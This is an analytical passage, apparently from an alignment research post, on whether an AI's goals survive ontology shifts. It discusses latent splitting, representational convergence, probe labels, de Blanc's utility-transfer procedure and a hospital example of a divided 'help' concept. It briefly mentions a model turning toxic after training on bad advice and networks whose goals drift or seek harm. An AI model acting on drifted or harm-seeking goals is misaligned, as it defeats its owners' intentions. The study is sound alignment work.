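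### Split latents and broken goals

The splitting of latents is largely an effect of the dictionary's training objective and leaves the network unchanged. It can therefore break a goal only if someone outside the network tied the goal to a latent in an old dictionary and then tried to move it to a new one.

To make this argument about the network itself, someone would have to show that the network's own concept changed, for example by comparing checkpoints, and that the goal depended on that concept. Even then, the goal might not break. In the linear network of Saxe and colleagues, the axis that separates animals from plants kept its direction when the network learned to distinguish canaries from salmon.

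A stable latent does not imply a stable goal either. GPT-4o's "toxic persona" latent existed both before and after training on bad advice, yet the model's behaviour changed substantially.

### Shared neighbours and shared goals

A more hopeful argument is that models converge, so goals will carry over from each model to the next. Wentworth and Lorell include the convergence reported by Huh and colleagues in their empirical evidence, along with how easily babies learn words and the success of merging networks, but their theorem doesn't depend on that convergence. The trend toward shared neighbours has held up in later calibrated comparisons, but these found little sign of a trend toward shared distances, and a goal usually depends on more than neighbours.

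The same goal can lead to different choices in two networks even if every outcome has the same nearest neighbour in both. Suppose a goal scores three outcomes by how far they lie along some direction, and one network places them at 0, 1 and 3 while another places them at 0, 1 and 9. The choice is between the middle outcome for certain, which scores 1 in both networks, and a gamble with a one-in-four chance of the farthest outcome and otherwise the outcome at 0. In the first network the gamble's expected score is $3/4 = 0.75$, so the certain outcome is better. In the second it is $9/4 = 2.25$, so the gamble is better.

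Perfect agreement on distances would remove this problem, but the two networks could still have different goals. Both could have exactly the same concept of harm, one because it avoids harm and the other because it seeks harm out. Convergence of concepts makes it easier to state the old goal in the new network, but doesn't make the new network adopt it.

### Readable concepts and trusted labels

The results on training against probes suggest that an owner may be able to reattach a goal after a concept shifts, if they have labels for that concept. Fresh probes could still detect harmfulness after the old probe had failed, but the researchers used human labels to find the right direction. "Readable" in these studies means that a probe can reproduce labels someone already has.

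Without such labels, nothing indicates which of the network's many directions the goal was about. The owner can use labels to reattach the goal, but only as precisely as the labels define it, so the problem of telling honest statements from honest-sounding ones remains.

The same limit is central to a debate about identifying concepts automatically. *implications of automated ontology identification* supposes that a method could find the right concept from a small, narrow set of answers to objective questions, even when the concept depends on human values. The set deliberately contains no information about values, so it is unclear where the method would get it. One commenter's first answer is that it comes from the assumption that there is a true boundary to find. That is a fair answer, but it means the result depends mostly on that assumption. If the natural abstraction view is right about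 the concept in question, the labels need only pick out one of a few candidates. If Yudkowsky is right about it, many boundaries will fit the labels, and the owner would do best to collect labels where those boundaries disagree, instead of adding more of the kind he already has.

### When a valued concept divides

Even perfect labels may leave open what the goal's owner wants. Suppose a hospital's system has the goal of giving patients as much "help" as possible, and it treats help as one thing. After further training, it distinguishes three kinds: 60% of past cases were reassurance, 30% were pain relief and 10% were cures. Everyone agrees on which cases are which.

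The system can now choose between an option that yields 10 units of reassurance and one that yields 12 cures. It might let every kind inherit the full value of the old concept and add up the units, or it might weight each kind by its share of past cases:

| Rule | 10 units of reassurance | 12 cures | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | $10$ | $12$ | Cures |
| Weighted by past frequency | $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ | $0.1 \times 12 = 1.2$ | Reassurance |

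Most readers will side with the plain sum because they think a cure is worth more than reassurance, an opinion the old goal never contained. To see this, suppose instead that cures had made up 60% of past cases and reassurance 10%, and that the choice was between 10 cures and 12 units of reassurance. The arithmetic is the same, but the plain sum now scores reassurance higher and the weighted rule scores cures higher, so readers who still favor cures have to side with the weighted rule.

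The plain sum gives every past case the value that the system gave it at the time. But the system valued the cases equally only because it couldn't tell them apart, not because it judged them equal. Someone could defend the weighted rule by treating frequency as evidence of intention. The people who set the goal mostly saw reassurance, so they probably had reassurance in mind, but a rare kind of help can easily be the most valuable one.

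The old goal doesn't determine which rule to use, because both rules rank options in the same order as the old goal did whenever the three kinds come in their usual proportions. An option that yields 100 units in the usual mix scores 100 under the plain sum and $0.6 \times 60 + 0.3 \times 30 + 0.1 \times 10 = 46$ under the weighted rule. An option that yields 200 units in that mix scores twice as much under both. The rankings can differ only when an option changes the mix, and a capable system that can produce one kind by itself will constantly have such options.

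Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes a default for cases like this. If a valued thing turns out to consist of something else, its value should carry over to that. A person who values warmth and learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles should go on valuing warmth, now understood as that motion. The principle works well when the value can carry over to only one thing. It is less clear, according to the article, if the person had used "warmth" for both fireplaces and chilli peppers. She might decide that there are two kinds of valuable warm things, much like the plain sum, or that one of them never really counted.

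The article on ontology identification raises the same difficulty for the diamond-making AI that learns about isotopes. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and the AI has to decide whether it counts. The article compares this to the question of how much to care about chimpanzees once we understand minds as collections of abilities, of which chimpanzees have some and lack others. All the facts could be known and the question would remain. Its advice is that the AI should ask its programmers about such cases. (If the AI's concept of a programmer has shifted too, it may have trouble finding them.)

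### What de Blanc's map can settle

De Blanc's remedy for an ontological crisis transfers a utility function from old states to new ones, and it gives an answer in the hospital case. The old model $O_0$ and the new model $O_1$ each have a finite list of hidden states. For every action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the chance of moving from any state to any other, and a matrix $A$ gives the chance of each observation in each state. The procedure looks for a map $\phi$ that assigns to every new state a probability distribution over the old ones, and a second map $\phi^{-1}$ in the other direction, which need not be an exact inverse.

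A good pair of maps lets each model stand in for the other. To predict the result of an action in the new model, the agent can translate its state into the old model, make the prediction there and translate back. The maps should make this come out nearly right, and do the same for observations:

$$\phi^{-1}\, T_0^x\, \phi \approx T_1^x, \qquad A_0\, \phi \approx A_1$$

together with the same conditions in the other direction. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and adds them up. A program starts from random maps and keeps making small changes that reduce the total. The value of a new state $s$ is then the average value of the old states it maps to:

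$$U_1(s) = \sum_{o} \phi(o \mid s)\, U(o)$$

In the corridor, the best result of ten runs matched the two ends of the five squares with the two ends of the four. It matched the second and fourth of the five squares with the second and third of the four, and split the middle square almost evenly between those two. The agent therefore still goes to the right end.

The corridor is an easy case because the goal concerned a square with an obvious counterpart. If the old goal had been to stand on the third of the four squares, the fourth of the five would get a value of 1 and the middle one about 0.5, only because the map doesn't determine which old square the middle one was. A system that maximises such averages would be treating this ambiguity as a fact about value. The article on ontology identification recommends asking the programmers instead.

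If each unit of help in the hospital example is its own small state, and the map matches all three kinds of help to the old state "help" with certainty, then each unit is worth 1 and the procedure gives the plain sum. How often the agent has been in a state doesn't affect the result, because the fit counts each state once. The weighted rule depends on each kind's share of the old concept, while $\phi$ gives the probability that something of that kind belonged to the old concept. For cures, the share is 0.1 and the probability is 1.

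The procedure can give other answers. If cured patients behave quite differently from reassured ones, the map may match cures only partly to "help", and the system will choose 10 units of reassurance if that match is below $10/12$, or about 0.83. The owner may think the best thing about a cure is that the patient goes home, but the map will treat this only as a difference from the usual case, because the maps depend only on how the states behave, not on what anyone values.

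De Blanc's procedure can identify which old state a new state most resembles for prediction, but it can't determine whether that resemblance should matter for the goal. The resemblance may be enough when the old concept is exactly the union of the new ones, as carbon is of its isotopes.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states, assumes the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, and takes too much computation for large models. To apply it to a trained network, someone would first have to extract a list of states and a table of transitions from it, using tools like probes and dictionaries.

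### Representing a concept without pursuing it

Despite their differences, Yudkowsky, Wentworth and Turner all treat getting an AI to pursue a concept as a separate problem from getting it to learn the concept. In the same exchange with Wentworth, Yudkowsky says he has a separate worry about whether present training methods can point an AI at a chosen goal, even if a compact translation of the goal exists, and he guesses that most of the disagreement lies there. Wentworth replies that he doesn't expect ordinary training to do it reliably either. Turner is more optimistic, but he still devotes most of his story to getting the diamond concept connected to behaviour after the network has learned it.

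The commenter who expects AIs to represent human values sees little reason for those representations to have much to do with the AI's own values. A detective needs an accurate idea of what a burglar wants, but having one doesn't make him want the same thing.

The experiments on splitting, universality, convergence and drift measured concepts, not goals. A direction that steers a model's behaviour may not represent a goal, since it may only change the subject, the tone or the character the model is playing.

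To test whether a network has a goal, a researcher would have to block its usual way of reaching a result and see whether it reaches the same result another way. Turner's diamond-seeker would have to find a new route to the diamond if someone blocked the old one, and ignore glass that looks like diamond. To study an ontology shift, the researcher would then have to change the network's concepts, by further training or by teaching it new facts about diamonds, and repeat the test. If the network now pursued only some of the things it used to pursue, its goal would have changed along with its concepts, though a probe for "diamond" might score the same before and after.
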